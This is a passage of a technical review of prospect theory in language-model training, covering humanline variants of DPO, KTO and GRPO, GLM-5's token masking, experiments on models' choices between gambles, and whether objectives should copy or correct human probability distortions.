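The ordinary online versions scored 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as the offline ones, and the humanline variants closed almost the whole gap without new data. The DPO comparison is especially well controlled because the offline and humanline versions used the same learning rate, $\beta$ and limit on the size of the gradient. For KTO, the humanline version's gradient limit was four times the offline version's.

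The claim that humanline training matches online training depends partly on the adjustment for answer length. Without it, humanline KTO won 14.7 per cent of comparisons, online KTO 19.5 per cent and plain offline KTO 14.1 per cent. The humanline model wrote shorter answers. For GRPO, the unadjusted scores were closer, at 18.1 per cent for humanline and 18.8 per cent for online. Adjusting for length is reasonable if a judge favours long answers for their own sake, but some longer answers may also be more useful.

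Liu and colleagues measured the computing time for GRPO on four H100 processors. Online training took more than 12 times as long as offline training, while the humanline variant took about twice as long as offline training, mainly because of the copying. The humanline variant was therefore over six times as fast as online training. Large systems often write answers and update the model at the same time, which the online runs in this test did not do, so the saving in those systems could be smaller. The abstract of their ICLR 2026 paper omits the speed figure.

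### What syncing changes

Syncing accounts for most of the improvement. When Liu and colleagues removed it, performance fell to about the level of offline training. Syncing without clipping closed much of the gap between offline and online training, but not all of it. Humanline sampling, which draws its cut-offs at random from a Beta distribution, did no better than fixed clipping and was less stable, so the part of the method closest to the theory brought no measurable benefit.

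Liu and colleagues justify syncing on the grounds that people judge a model against a standard that changes as the model improves. This reason concerns prospect theory's reference point, not its probability weighting. They did not test whether people's standards change this way, and syncing also has mechanical effects that could explain the gain.

One such effect is visible in DPO, where the push on a pair of answers weakens as the gap between their log-ratios grows. With a fixed reference model and $\beta$ = 0.1, a gap of 30 reduces the push to 5 per cent of its maximum. Syncing resets the gap, because the log-ratios then measure only the latest update. If the new gap is 1, the push is 48 per cent of its maximum. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The policy therefore keeps learning from pairs that would have little effect with a fixed reference model. It can also drift further from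 the initial model, because the reference no longer holds it there. Liu and colleagues kept $\beta$ the same across versions, so their comparison does not show whether a smaller $\beta$ would achieve some of the same effect.

The timing of the copy matters too. If training copied the policy after every update, the policy and its copy would be identical whenever the loss was calculated, and every log-ratio would be zero. An earlier method copies after the update, but less often. In the best setting Liu and colleagues found for it, with a copy every 1,024 steps, it performed much worse than humanline syncing. The two methods differ in both timing and frequency, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

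Frequent copying can make training unstable. On the instruction task, humanline GRPO did equally well with any $k$ up to 4, and gradually worse as $k$ rose above 4. On mathematics, copying at every step made the reward collapse, and $k$ had to be between 12 and 24.

### How close the data must already be

Humanline does not make every dataset suitable for training. Liu and colleagues divided their data into quarters by the average log-probability that the initial reference model gave each answer's tokens. DPO training on the lowest quarter, with averages from −1.03 to −0.36 (typical token probabilities of about 0.36 to 0.70), gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. The better data were therefore answers that were already quite likely under the initial model.

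The answers in the main offline dataset came from a copy of Llama3-8B-Instruct, the model from which training started. They were offline because they stayed fixed during training, but at the start they closely resembled the policy's own answers. When the answers came from Gemma2-9B-Instruct instead, the humanline variants of all three losses still scored well above the offline versions.

The choice of data made a larger difference when Liu and colleagues trained Gemma2-27B-Instruct with DPO:

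| Training | Adjusted win rate | Unadjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 35.5 |
| Offline, Llama answers | 48.6 | 32.4 |
| Offline, Llama answers, humanline | 56.3 | 44.5 |
| Offline, Gemma answers | 56.6 | 45.2 |
| Offline, Gemma answers, humanline | 67.5 | 61.4 |
| Online | 66.5 | 74.2 |

Using answers from a related model raised the adjusted score about as much as using the humanline variant did, and only the two together matched online training. In unadjusted comparisons, the combination was still almost 13 points behind online training.

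Liu and colleagues say results are poor for unlikely answers because clipping is more frequent, which leaves fewer tokens to learn from. They describe the match with online training as an observed pattern that is not guaranteed to hold, and they leave open whether some tasks require online data. No one appears to have published an independent replication of the win rates.

### Mathematics with older samples

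In the mathematics experiment, a program rather than a person judged the answers. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, mainly rewarding correct answers, with some credit for format. The ordinary version collected new samples from the policy at every step. Another version collected 64 times as many samples every 64 steps, so the total data was the same, but the samples were up to 63 updates old by the end of each cycle.

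With ordinary GRPO, sampling less often gave significantly worse results. The humanline variant caught up with online training within 1,000 steps. After 1,600 steps, both solved 59.3 per cent of the MATH500 test problems, though the margin of 1.9 points on each figure leaves room for a difference of a few points. By then, online training had collected new samples 1,600 times and the humanline variant only 25 times.

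Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception might matter even here because the model reasons in language. A simpler possible explanation is that updates based on old samples are unstable and the two changes limit the damage. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) supports this explanation. It presents a version of GRPO that separates sampling from training and addresses the instability caused by very old samples. The method's design does not involve human perception, but it saved considerable time across several models and reasoning tests while maintaining or improving performance.

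*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that, with Qwen3-8B-Base, increasing the updates per batch of samples from 4 to 16 lowered average accuracy for GRPO and two similar methods. A test that identifies which old tokens can still count as samples from the current policy accepted 80 to 95 per cent of tokens and improved all three methods at every level of staleness. The test is designed to recover the policy's own distribution, so selecting tokens can help even without modelling how humans distort probabilities.

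### GLM-5's token masking

According to Chicago Booth's article, Ethayarajh said that GLM-5, a large Chinese model, used a scalable combination of online and humanline alignment. The model's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes a method resembling humanline clipping but justifies it differently.

Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained GLM-5 to carry out long tasks, such as fixing software. Some processors generated attempts while others updated the model, so one attempt could contain tokens from several versions of it. Finding the exact old probabilities would have required storing many of those versions. The developers instead recorded each token's probability when the model generated it. They excluded a token from the gradient if the ratio between its current and recorded probabilities was above or below a fixed range.

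According to the report, this masking prevents instability when the policy has changed too much. The report compares the method with IcePop, an earlier technique for cases where the text-generation software and the training software assign different probabilities to the same token. The developers used IcePop itself when training GLM-5 on reasoning, masking tokens if the ratio of those two probabilities was below 0.5 or above 2. *Humanline* is not among the report's 63 references.

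Humanline clipping and GLM-5's masking share the two-sided limit, but their ratios differ. GLM-5's ratio compares the current policy with the version that generated the token, so it measures how outdated the sample is. With offline data, the humanline ratio compares the policy with a recent copy of itself, which may never have generated anything like the answer. Ethayarajh's remark fairly describes the resemblance, but it is not evidence that GLM-5's developers took the idea from *Humanline* or that the masking works by imitating human perception.

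*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the masking more directly, by training a 30-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems using Python. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, but GRPO with the two-sided masking remained stable. On BeyondAIME, a set of difficult competition problems, the masked version scored 70.8 per cent, compared with 54.8 for ordinary GRPO before the collapse. The developers of GLM-5.2 used the larger method that includes this masking.

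Hou and colleagues also give stability as the reason for masking, and they do not cite *Humanline*. They allowed ratios from 0.2 to 4.0 for coding tasks, almost the same range as humanline clipping, and from 0.7 to 6.0 for mathematics. Developers can therefore arrive at a range like Humanline's without assuming anything about how people perceive probability.

### Other explanations for the advantage of online training

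One established explanation is coverage, meaning how well the training data represent the answers that a good policy would give. As an online policy improves, it writes better answers and then learns from them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) formalizes this idea. It proves that any method limited to comparisons of the starting model's answers needs an amount of data that grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. Halving the error therefore quadruples this minimum. The paper also proves an exponential separation between such methods and on-policy DPO with large enough batches.

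Coverage may not fully explain the gap between online and offline training. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested several explanations in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) and concluded that neither the coverage nor the quality of offline data convincingly explained it alone. They also found that offline training made models better at telling which of two answers people prefer but worse at writing good answers, while online training had the opposite effect. A model can therefore learn to rank the answers in a dataset correctly without becoming much more likely to write the best ones.

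*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that online comparisons use fresh answers from the current policy, so they expose ranking mistakes that a fixed set of comparisons may miss. It adds that they cannot help much with good behaviour that the policy rarely produces.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) attributes much of the advantage to the separate preference model that repeated rounds of DPO usually use to judge new answers, rather than to the samples. Ordinary offline DPO learns preferences only implicitly. Zhang found in controlled experiments that the separate model was a key factor, and built an offline method that uses one. The separate model cannot explain the gap in Liu and colleagues' instruction-following experiments, because ArmoRM judged both the offline and the online answers.

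In these experiments, online DPO and KTO replaced the reference model at the start of each round, or about every 32 steps, while the offline versions kept the initial one, so the comparison changed both the data and the reference model. Given how much syncing the reference model improved offline training, some of the apparent advantage of online data may have come from these updates. Training on online data with a fixed reference model would help separate the two effects.

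If the perceptual account is correct, the right distortion should improve training even on fresh samples from the current policy. Adding the humanline changes to online training raised the adjusted win rates by 0.3 points for KTO, 1.9 for DPO and 1.1 for GRPO. Each score has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, so these gains are too small to distinguish from chance. Liu and colleagues expected little improvement because they consider online samples already close to human perception. But one would also expect little improvement if syncing and clipping mainly compensate for old data.

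## Language models faced with gambles

Researchers have tested how language models choose between gambles by giving them the kinds of problems that psychologists give to people. A training objective that borrows from prospect theory does not determine how the trained model will choose.

### From choices to parameters

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) used a simple test of loss aversion. They offered models coin tosses with a possible gain of 6 dollars and a possible loss that varied. If a model accepts a possible loss of 4 dollars but refuses one of 5, its loss-aversion coefficient λ lies between 6/5 and 6/4, and they record the midpoint, 1.35.

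Most studies estimate several parameters at once. They ask each question many times, because a model's answers vary, and assume that the chance of choosing option A over option B is

$$P(A)=\sigma\big(s\,[V(A)-V(B)]\big)$$

where $V$ is an option's score under prospect theory and $s$ is the chooser's decisiveness. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $s$ added: the larger $s$ is, the more reliably the chooser takes the option with the higher score. A computer then searches for the parameter values whose predictions come closest to the recorded choices. Researchers judge the fit by the average error, by the correlation between predicted and actual choices, or by McFadden's R², which is 0 when the theory predicts no better than guessing.

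### Loss aversion close to 1

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave nine models choices between a sure amount and an even-odds gamble, with sums from £0.20 to £12. Estimates of the loss-aversion parameter λ ran from 0.88 to 1.59, mostly well below human estimates. Prospect theory fitted best for eight of the models and predicted between 73 and 95 per cent of choices, but no formula fitted Llama 4 Maverick well. Since every gamble had even odds, the experiment could not measure how the models' weighting changes with probability.

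The same models also rated how each outcome would feel. When they rated one outcome at a time, eight of the nine rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. This difference largely disappeared in their choices, and the ratings did not reliably predict choices better than the sums of money did, so a model's statements about feelings are a poor substitute for testing its choices.

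*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found a λ of about 1 for Qwen3 models that reason before answering.

### When words replace the odds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, gave seven models 35 pairs of gambles from an earlier study of people in Vietnam, and asked about each pair 256 times. They told the models to answer without reasoning or, for the two that reason by design, without calculating expected values. With the odds in numbers, the results were:

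| Model | λ | γ | Average error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.753 | 0.332 | 0.092 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.577 | 0.155 | 0.132 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 3.645 | 0.047 | 0.116 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.91 | 0.896 | 0.257 | 0.067 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.21 | 0.867 | 0.161 | 0.225 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4.00 | 2.888 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | 0.814 | 0.134 | 0.225 |

Wang, Lin and colleagues counted a fit as reliable if the average error was at most 0.20 and R² was at least 0.10, which excludes Llama and Qwen2.5 14B. Qwen2.5 7B meets both criteria and has the smallest error of all the models, but its λ is 0.01, meaning that losses hardly affect its choices. That value is at the edge of the range they searched and its confidence interval reaches 0.58, so a fit can predict choices accurately without giving a believable parameter.

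The researchers then expressed the odds in words. To find the probability a model associated with "likely", they offered it a choice between a "likely" chance of 100 dollars and various numerical chances of the same prize, and noted the numerical chance at which it was indifferent between the two. The parameters changed when phrases chosen this way replaced the numbers. Mistral's λ rose from 0.57 to 2.26 when words described only the riskier option. For Qwen2.5 32B, one of the steadier models, λ ranged from 0.95 to 2.01 across four versions of the test.

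Some of that movement may come from replacing numerical probabilities with phrases. Qwen2.5 32B treated "somewhat likely" as 46 per cent and "almost certain" as 97.5 per cent. The researchers used these phrases in place of 10 and 90 per cent for the two outcomes of a single gamble, although the model's values for them add up to about 144 per cent. Scaled to add up to 100, those values become 32 and 68 per cent.

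### Stated odds and past results

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States. It used three pairs of gambles, each presented once as gains and once as losses, and either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option.

The models fell into two groups. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had correlations of at least 0.86 with those of an agent that always takes the option with the higher expected value. For leading conversational models, the correlation was below 0.5. Neither group chose much like people, as the highest correlation between any leading model's choices and those of the human participants was 0.42. Comparisons within model families suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains most of the difference between the two groups.

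The table gives the fitted value-function exponent α, the weighting parameter γ, and the correlation between the fitted theory and the choices:

| Chooser | α, stated | γ, stated | Fit, stated | α, history | γ, history | Fit, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 0.55 | 1.53 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
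| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.53 |

When a history of outcomes replaced stated odds, the choices of every leading model moved away from expected value, moderately for reasoning models and much further for conversational ones. People's choices moved slightly towards it. This comparison differs somewhat from the description-experience gap studied in humans, because nobody had to decide when to stop sampling and the whole history stayed in view.

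### Different parameters, the same choices

These gambles cannot establish that GPT-5.1 overweights small chances, even though the near-perfect fit suggests it does, with a γ of 0.81 that gives a 10 per cent chance a weight of 0.14. In all three pairs, the fitted values give the higher score to the option with the higher expected value. So do an α of 1.33 and a γ of 1.16, which give a 10 per cent chance a weight of only 0.07, and so does a theory with no distortion. (This check is not in the paper.) The paper's confidence intervals show the same problem. For GPT-5.1 with stated odds, the interval for α runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes the published estimate of 0.87.

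Loss aversion is harder still to isolate. In a choice between two possible losses, λ multiplies both scores, so doubling λ has the same effect as doubling $s$. None of these gambles mixes a gain with a loss, so a high λ could mean only that someone chose more consistently between losses than between gains. For this reason, Ge and colleagues preferred a version of the theory that drops λ and estimates decisiveness separately for gains and losses. When they fitted both versions to the human answers with stated odds, the version with λ estimated it at 66. The version without λ estimated decisiveness at 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses, which would mean that people chose between losses almost at random. Both versions had an average squared error of 0.004.

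Even a precisely estimated curve describes a model's choices without explaining them. Kahneman and Tversky explained the human curves by diminishing sensitivity, but a model could produce similar answers by imitating text about people, making arithmetical errors or favouring whichever option is certain. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that prospect theory described models' choices best when it included a general tendency to accept or avoid gambles, whatever the sums involved. The mean R² was 0.51, so even this version left much unexplained. To identify a mechanism, researchers would need a test for which these explanations predict different results, such as making the same gamble harder to calculate and seeing how the choices change.

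### A curve bent the other way

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, reported that language models showed the opposite of the usual human distortion. They tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on the Cambridge Gambling Task, with 120 people for comparison. In this task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player sees how many boxes there are of each colour, guesses the colour of the box with the coin, and bets part of their points on that guess.

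All five models had a higher distortion parameter than the people did. Li and colleagues interpret this to mean that the models treat high chances as even higher and low chances as even lower. That would give an S-shaped curve, whereas people usually have an inverse S. The researchers checked that the estimates had converged, meaning that repeated runs of the fitting procedure agreed, but this does not measure how well the formula predicts choices.

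The models named the more common colour nearly every time, even when the split was only six to four. This is the best strategy for anyone who knows the true odds, so the high parameter may partly reflect decisive choice. The bets are inconclusive. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini staked about 90 per cent of their points at every split, as a player might if they thought a 60 per cent chance was nearly certain. Gemini usually staked less than 30 per cent, which counts as risk aversion in the fitted formula. People raised their bets much more than the models did as the odds improved.

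In another task, players learned about four decks of cards from wins and penalties, and every model except GPT-4o had a higher λ than people did. This result conflicts with Marks and Vollberg's estimates near 1, but the task, the models and the formula all differed.

### Prompts and familiar problems

Giving a model a persona can change its estimated λ. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) estimated a λ of 1.54 for Qwen2.5 32B with a neutral prompt. When they told it to play a man called Joseph or a woman called Kelly, λ fell to 0.80 for both. Its probability weighting for gains stayed almost linear throughout (γ between 0.97 and 1.00). The drop in λ may be an artefact of the fitting, because the three parameters for losses were exactly 0.80, 0.60 and 0.70 in both roles, which could happen if the search stopped at preset values. The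 fit for losses was also only moderate (R² = 0.61).

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two models 400 detailed personas. The average λ was about 0.5 for Llama 3 8B and 1.03 for OLMo 2 7B. Neither the persona's age nor its gender made a significant difference.

The models' training data probably also included discussions of prospect theory, so they may repeat its textbook answers. Ge and colleagues avoided exact copies of the classic problems, but one of their pairs offers a 33 per cent chance of 100 or a 34 per cent chance of 96, which is Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais problem with the payoffs divided by 25. Wang, Lin and colleagues used published gambles unchanged.

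Yechiam and Tarabeih showed that such text can strongly affect a model's answers when it is in the prompt. GPT-4o had a λ of 1.09 by default. Its λ was 1.79 after it read the abstract of Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, which reports strong loss aversion in people, and 1.04 after it read the abstract of a re-analysis that found almost no loss aversion. The difference was smaller for Qwen2.5 72B, which had a λ of 1.17 with the first abstract and 1.05 with the second. The instruction to answer using only the information provided also encourages copying. The experiment makes the textbook explanation plausible but doesn't measure its effect, because text seen in training may affect a model differently from text in a prompt.

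### Before and after preference training

Several studies have measured language models' risky choices before and after further training. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B to be harmless, helpful and honest. The original model mostly described itself as risk-neutral. The fine-tuned model described itself as risk-averse in 98 per cent of its answers and put less money into risky investments. This is evidence of greater caution, but the study did not estimate the loss-aversion coefficient λ.

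Ge and colleagues tested Olmo 3 models saved at successive stages of training, including before and after DPO, and found no systematic change. When the odds were stated, the 7-billion-parameter conversational model had an α of 0.88 before and after DPO, and its γ went from 0.80 to 0.81. DPO's curve falls more steeply for losses than it rises for gains, so DPO should have had a visible effect if a loss function's shape passed directly into a model's choices. However, the test used three pairs of gambles and could easily have missed a modest effect.

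The clearest evidence comes from Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*. They simulated people with known attitudes to risk, recorded which gambles they chose, and trained six models on those choices with DPO. Models trained on a person with a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25 matched 85 to 93 per cent of that person's new choices. Models trained on a strongly risk-seeking person matched 94 to 98 per cent. The same loss function taught opposite attitudes, depending on the data. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports similar control with another method. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.0045 and measured 0.00456 on choices the model had not seen.

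None of these experiments used KTO, so they don't show whether it makes a model loss-averse in its own choices. I see no reason in its formula to expect this. The "loss" in KTO is a fall in an answer's log-ratio, and the formula doesn't include the money at stake in a gamble. If people label "accept the bet" as good, training makes that answer more likely, whether the bet risks one dollar or a thousand.

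Standard KTO gives gains and losses equal weight, but even setting $\lambda_U$ to 2.25 times $\lambda_D$ would not by itself make a model averse to losing money. If people favour "accept" over "refuse" by 60 to 40, like the earlier split over answers A and B, the first push on "accept" is 0.6 − 0.4 × 2.25 = −0.3 and the first push on "refuse" is 0.4 − 0.6 × 2.25 = −0.95. Both pushes are negative, but the one on "refuse" is stronger, so a model that began evenly divided would still move towards accepting. If the split were reversed, it would move towards refusing the same bet. A model trained with KTO could still learn loss aversion from labels given by loss-averse people, but so could a model trained on the same labels with an ordinary classifier's loss.

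## Should an objective copy people's distortions or correct for them?

A language model can learn loss aversion from people's labels whatever the shape of its training loss, and it could learn distorted probability weights the same way. Whether that is desirable depends on how a developer uses prospect theory. A developer can use it to predict what people will do, to infer what they want from choices in which they misweigh the odds, or to set the machine's own objective. Only the last use requires the distortion to be worth having.

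### Predicting a driver at a yellow light

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people recruited online to imagine approaching a yellow light on the way to return a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a 500-dollar ticket. If they stopped, they would pay a fine for returning the car late. The chance of a red light was either 5 or 95 per cent. In both cases, more people chose to stop than to accelerate, although accelerating was the better choice on average when the chance was 5 per cent.

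Prospect theory can explain this caution. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, a 5 per cent chance of losing 500 dollars feels as bad as a certain loss of about 41 dollars, although the average loss is 25 dollars. A driver with those weights would stop even if the late fine were 35 dollars.

Kwon and colleagues report that cumulative prospect theory predicted the answers better than a standard model in which people usually choose the option with higher expected reward but sometimes err. Prospect theory also had more parameters to adjust. In a second study, a robot arm stacked cups alongside a person. When it used prospect theory to anticipate the person's cautious choices, it kept out of their way, and people finished the task more efficiently and preferred working with it.

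The robot maximised its own expected reward throughout and used the distorted weights only to predict what its partner would do.

### Learning what people want from distorted choices

Inference is harder because the same choice can reflect either strong feelings about an outcome or an exaggerated weight on its probability. Suppose someone minds a collision as much as a 100-minute delay, and gives a 1 per cent chance of a collision a weight of 0.04, as on the 1992 curve for losses. If value is linear, this person will accept a detour of up to 4 minutes to avoid the risk. A robot that assumes the person weights probabilities accurately will infer that a collision is as bad as a 400-minute delay. It will then predict that the person would accept a 200-minute detour to avoid a 50 per cent chance of a collision, when they would accept at most 45 minutes.

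Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested whether a learner that allows for distorted weights avoids this mistake. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in spaces such as corridors and doorways. In each scene the robot could choose from seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left, and they simulated each action 50 times to get a range of possible outcomes. Five features described each outcome, including progress towards the goal, distance from pedestrians and number of collisions.

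Simulated teachers then compared pairs of actions. One teacher maximised expected utility, and two others followed cumulative prospect theory with moderate or strong distortions. One learner used these comparisons to estimate how much each feature mattered, assuming that the teacher maximised expected utility. Another estimated the prospect-theory parameters as well.

The researchers measured regret, which is how much worse the learner's choice of action in a new scene is than the teacher's. They averaged it over five runs and plotted it against the number of comparisons. With the expected-utility teacher, the simpler learner had lower regret because the prospect-theory learner had to estimate parameters it did not need. With both prospect-theory teachers, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily as the number of comparisons grew, while the simpler learner's remained higher.

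This shows that the learner can recover a teacher's distortion when it is of the kind the learner assumes. No people took part, and the moderate teacher distorts the odds more than Tversky and Kahneman's students did, because Tung and colleagues put the 1992 parameters into Prelec's formula. With a γ of 0.61, that formula gives a 1 per cent chance of a gain a weight of 0.079, compared with 0.055 under the 1992 formula.

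Regret also doesn't settle whether an objective should copy people's distortions or correct for them. It compares the learner's action with the one the teacher would choose with the distortion in place, so a learner scores well by choosing as the teacher does. A learner that kept the teacher's priorities but weighted the odds accurately might choose differently and score worse.

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan examined what happens when a learner assumes the wrong kind of bias. They too simulated people, because nobody can observe a real person's true rewards to check inferences against. They found that treating a systematically biased person as merely inconsistent could be worse than learning nothing. With 64 equally likely sets of rewards, for example, a learner that learns nothing gives the true set a probability of 1.6 per cent, and one with the wrong model can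 end up giving it less. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but had inexact parameters still did better than one that assumed inconsistency.

A bias can also make behaviour more informative if the learner models it correctly. A far-sighted driver may stay in lane whether or not they care about speed, but a short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to overtake, which reveals the preference. In small random problems, every bias that Chan and colleagues tried made behaviour more informative at some setting, except the one based on prospect theory. Their version had loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity but no probability weighting, so the result does not show whether distorted weights make choices more or less informative.

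### From inference to imitation

Once a learner has estimated a person's distortion, it can use that distortion in its own objective. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) presents a system that does this for uses such as automated investment advice. The system starts with a list of candidate distortion functions, all treated as equally probable, and asks the client to choose between pairs of portfolios. After each choice, it updates the probabilities, allowing for careless answers, and selects the next pair based on the answers so far. It then trains a policy to minimise the client's losses as weighted by the most probable function.

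Their mathematics allows very general functions, including some that measure only how much a loss varies. Such a measure gives a guaranteed loss of 100 a score of zero and an even chance of losing 0 or 1 a positive score, so a system that minimised it would choose to lose 100. An accurate description of someone's attitude may therefore be a poor objective, even for that person.

### Taking the distortion out of health preferences

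Health economists have long used prospect theory to correct for people's distortions. They need to score how good it is to live in a given state of health, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. In the standard gamble, a person imagines choosing between living in that state for certain and taking a gamble that gives full health with probability $p$ and death otherwise. The interviewer varies $p$ until the person finds the options equally good. Under expected utility, the utility of the state is then $p$.

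Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed using prospect theory to interpret people's answers and expected utility to make the decision. They considered expected utility the right standard for decisions but an inaccurate description of how people answer questions. If people distort probabilities when they answer, treating $p$ as the utility builds the distortion into every recommendation based on it.

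Their correction assumes that the person treats the certain state as the reference point. If its utility is $U$, full health is a gain of $1-U$ and death is a loss of $U$. The two options are equally good when

$$w^{+}(p)\,(1-U)=\lambda\,w^{-}(1-p)\,U\quad\Longrightarrow\quad U=\frac{w^{+}(p)}{w^{+}(p)+\lambda\,w^{-}(1-p)}$$

Suppose a person with chronic back pain would accept the gamble only if the chance of full health were at least 90 per cent. On the 1992 curves, the 90 per cent chance of a gain has a weight of 0.71 and the 10 per cent chance of death has a weight of 0.17. The utility of living with back pain is then:

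| Correction | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability weighting only | 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.17) | 0.81 |
| Loss aversion only (λ = 2.25) | 0.90 / (0.90 + 2.25 × 0.10) | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.71 / (0.71 + 2.25 × 0.17) | 0.65 |

Without the correction, the person's insistence on a 90 per cent chance suggests that they find back pain almost as good as full health. The correction accounts for the part of that insistence that comes from the extra weight they give to a small chance of death.

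The difference matters when a health service compares treatments by quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply years of life by their utility. Curing the pain for ten years gains 1 QALY without the correction and 3.5 with it. Extending the life of someone who will remain in pain by ten years gains 9 QALYs without the correction and 6.5 with it. The correction therefore favours some patients over others, and an error in the correction would also favour some patients over others.

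### How reliable is the correction?

The utility in the example depends on the reference point. *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities* (van Osch, Wakker and colleagues, 2004) gives formulas for two alternatives. The utility is $w^{+}(0.9)$, or 0.71, if the person regards every outcome as a gain compared with death, and $1-w^{-}(0.1)$, or 0.83, if they regard every outcome as a loss compared with full health.

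Van Osch and colleagues compared these corrections on the answers of 43 people about six states of rheumatoid arthritis. They also used the time trade-off, a method without probabilities in which people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer life in the worse state. Treating all outcomes as gains brought the standard gamble utilities closest to the time trade-off utilities. But the researchers preferred the correction with the certain state as the reference point, which gave lower utilities, and concluded that the time trade-off utilities were too high. Loss aversion can raise the utilities from both methods, so agreement between them doesn't show that either is right.

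People also differ too much for one set of parameters to suit everybody. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured value and weighting functions separately for 97 students. The fitted weighting curves for gains had the usual inverse S-shape for 58 per cent of the students and bent the other way for 42 per cent. A correction based on the usual curve would have pushed the second group's answers in the wrong direction.

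With individual corrections, the average utility of the mildest state fell from 0.75 to 0.51 on the standard gamble and from 0.67 to 0.49 on the time trade-off. The methods no longer differed by a statistically significant amount for any of the three states tested. When the researchers fitted the usual formulas to each student instead of using the measured weights directly, significant differences remained. The corrected figures are also very low. The official Dutch value for the mildest state, from a sample of the general population, is 0.876.

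Asking people to compare two risky options, instead of a risky option and a certain one, may avoid some of the distortion. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) asked 65 students to compare a 35 per cent chance of living in some state of health with a chance of full health, where the alternative in both gambles was death. If a 28 per cent chance of full health is just as good, expected utility gives the state a utility of 0.28/0.35 = 0.80. Correcting the answers with prospect theory made them more consistent when one option was certain, but not when both were risky. For an engineer who collects preferences, changing the question may be safer than correcting the answers with a weighting curve estimated from other people.

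All these corrections treat the distortion as something to remove. Lipman and colleagues decline to call departures from expected utility irrational, and use prospect theory only to interpret the answers. If the extra weight on a small chance of death expresses an attitude that people endorse on reflection, removing it discards part of what they want.

### The case against copying

The oldest argument that such an attitude is mistaken uses the independence axiom. Collins applies the axiom to Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais problem in *anomalies in expected utility theory*. In both pairs of gambles, there is a 66 per cent chance that the choice makes no difference. Otherwise, the choice is between 2,400 for certain and 33 chances in 34 of 2,500. The axiom therefore requires the same choice in both pairs, but most people choose differently in each.

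Someone who breaks the axiom can also lose money through a series of trades, each of which looks attractive. Take an agent with the 1992 median parameters and a ticket for the two-round game from the 1979 experiments. It has a 25 per cent chance of surviving the first round, and the ticket then pays 3,000. Beforehand, the agent prefers an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 in the second round, so it will pay 10 to exchange its ticket. If it survives, it prefers the certain 3,000 and will pay 100 to change back. It ends up 10 worse off than if it had kept the original ticket, or 110 worse off if it survives. (The agent accepts the first exchange even if it counts the 10 as a possible loss.)

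An agent accepts both trades only if it replans without foreseeing its own later choices, like the naive gambler in the casino. The argument therefore applies more to agents designed this way than to others.

Another objection is that some of the distortion is error. Oprea's participants made similar mistakes when valuing boxes of money that involved no risk, although unclear instructions seem to explain much of that result. Someone who overvalues a lottery ticket because they cannot easily combine its prize and its odds would presumably want a machine to help with the calculation rather than repeat the mistake.

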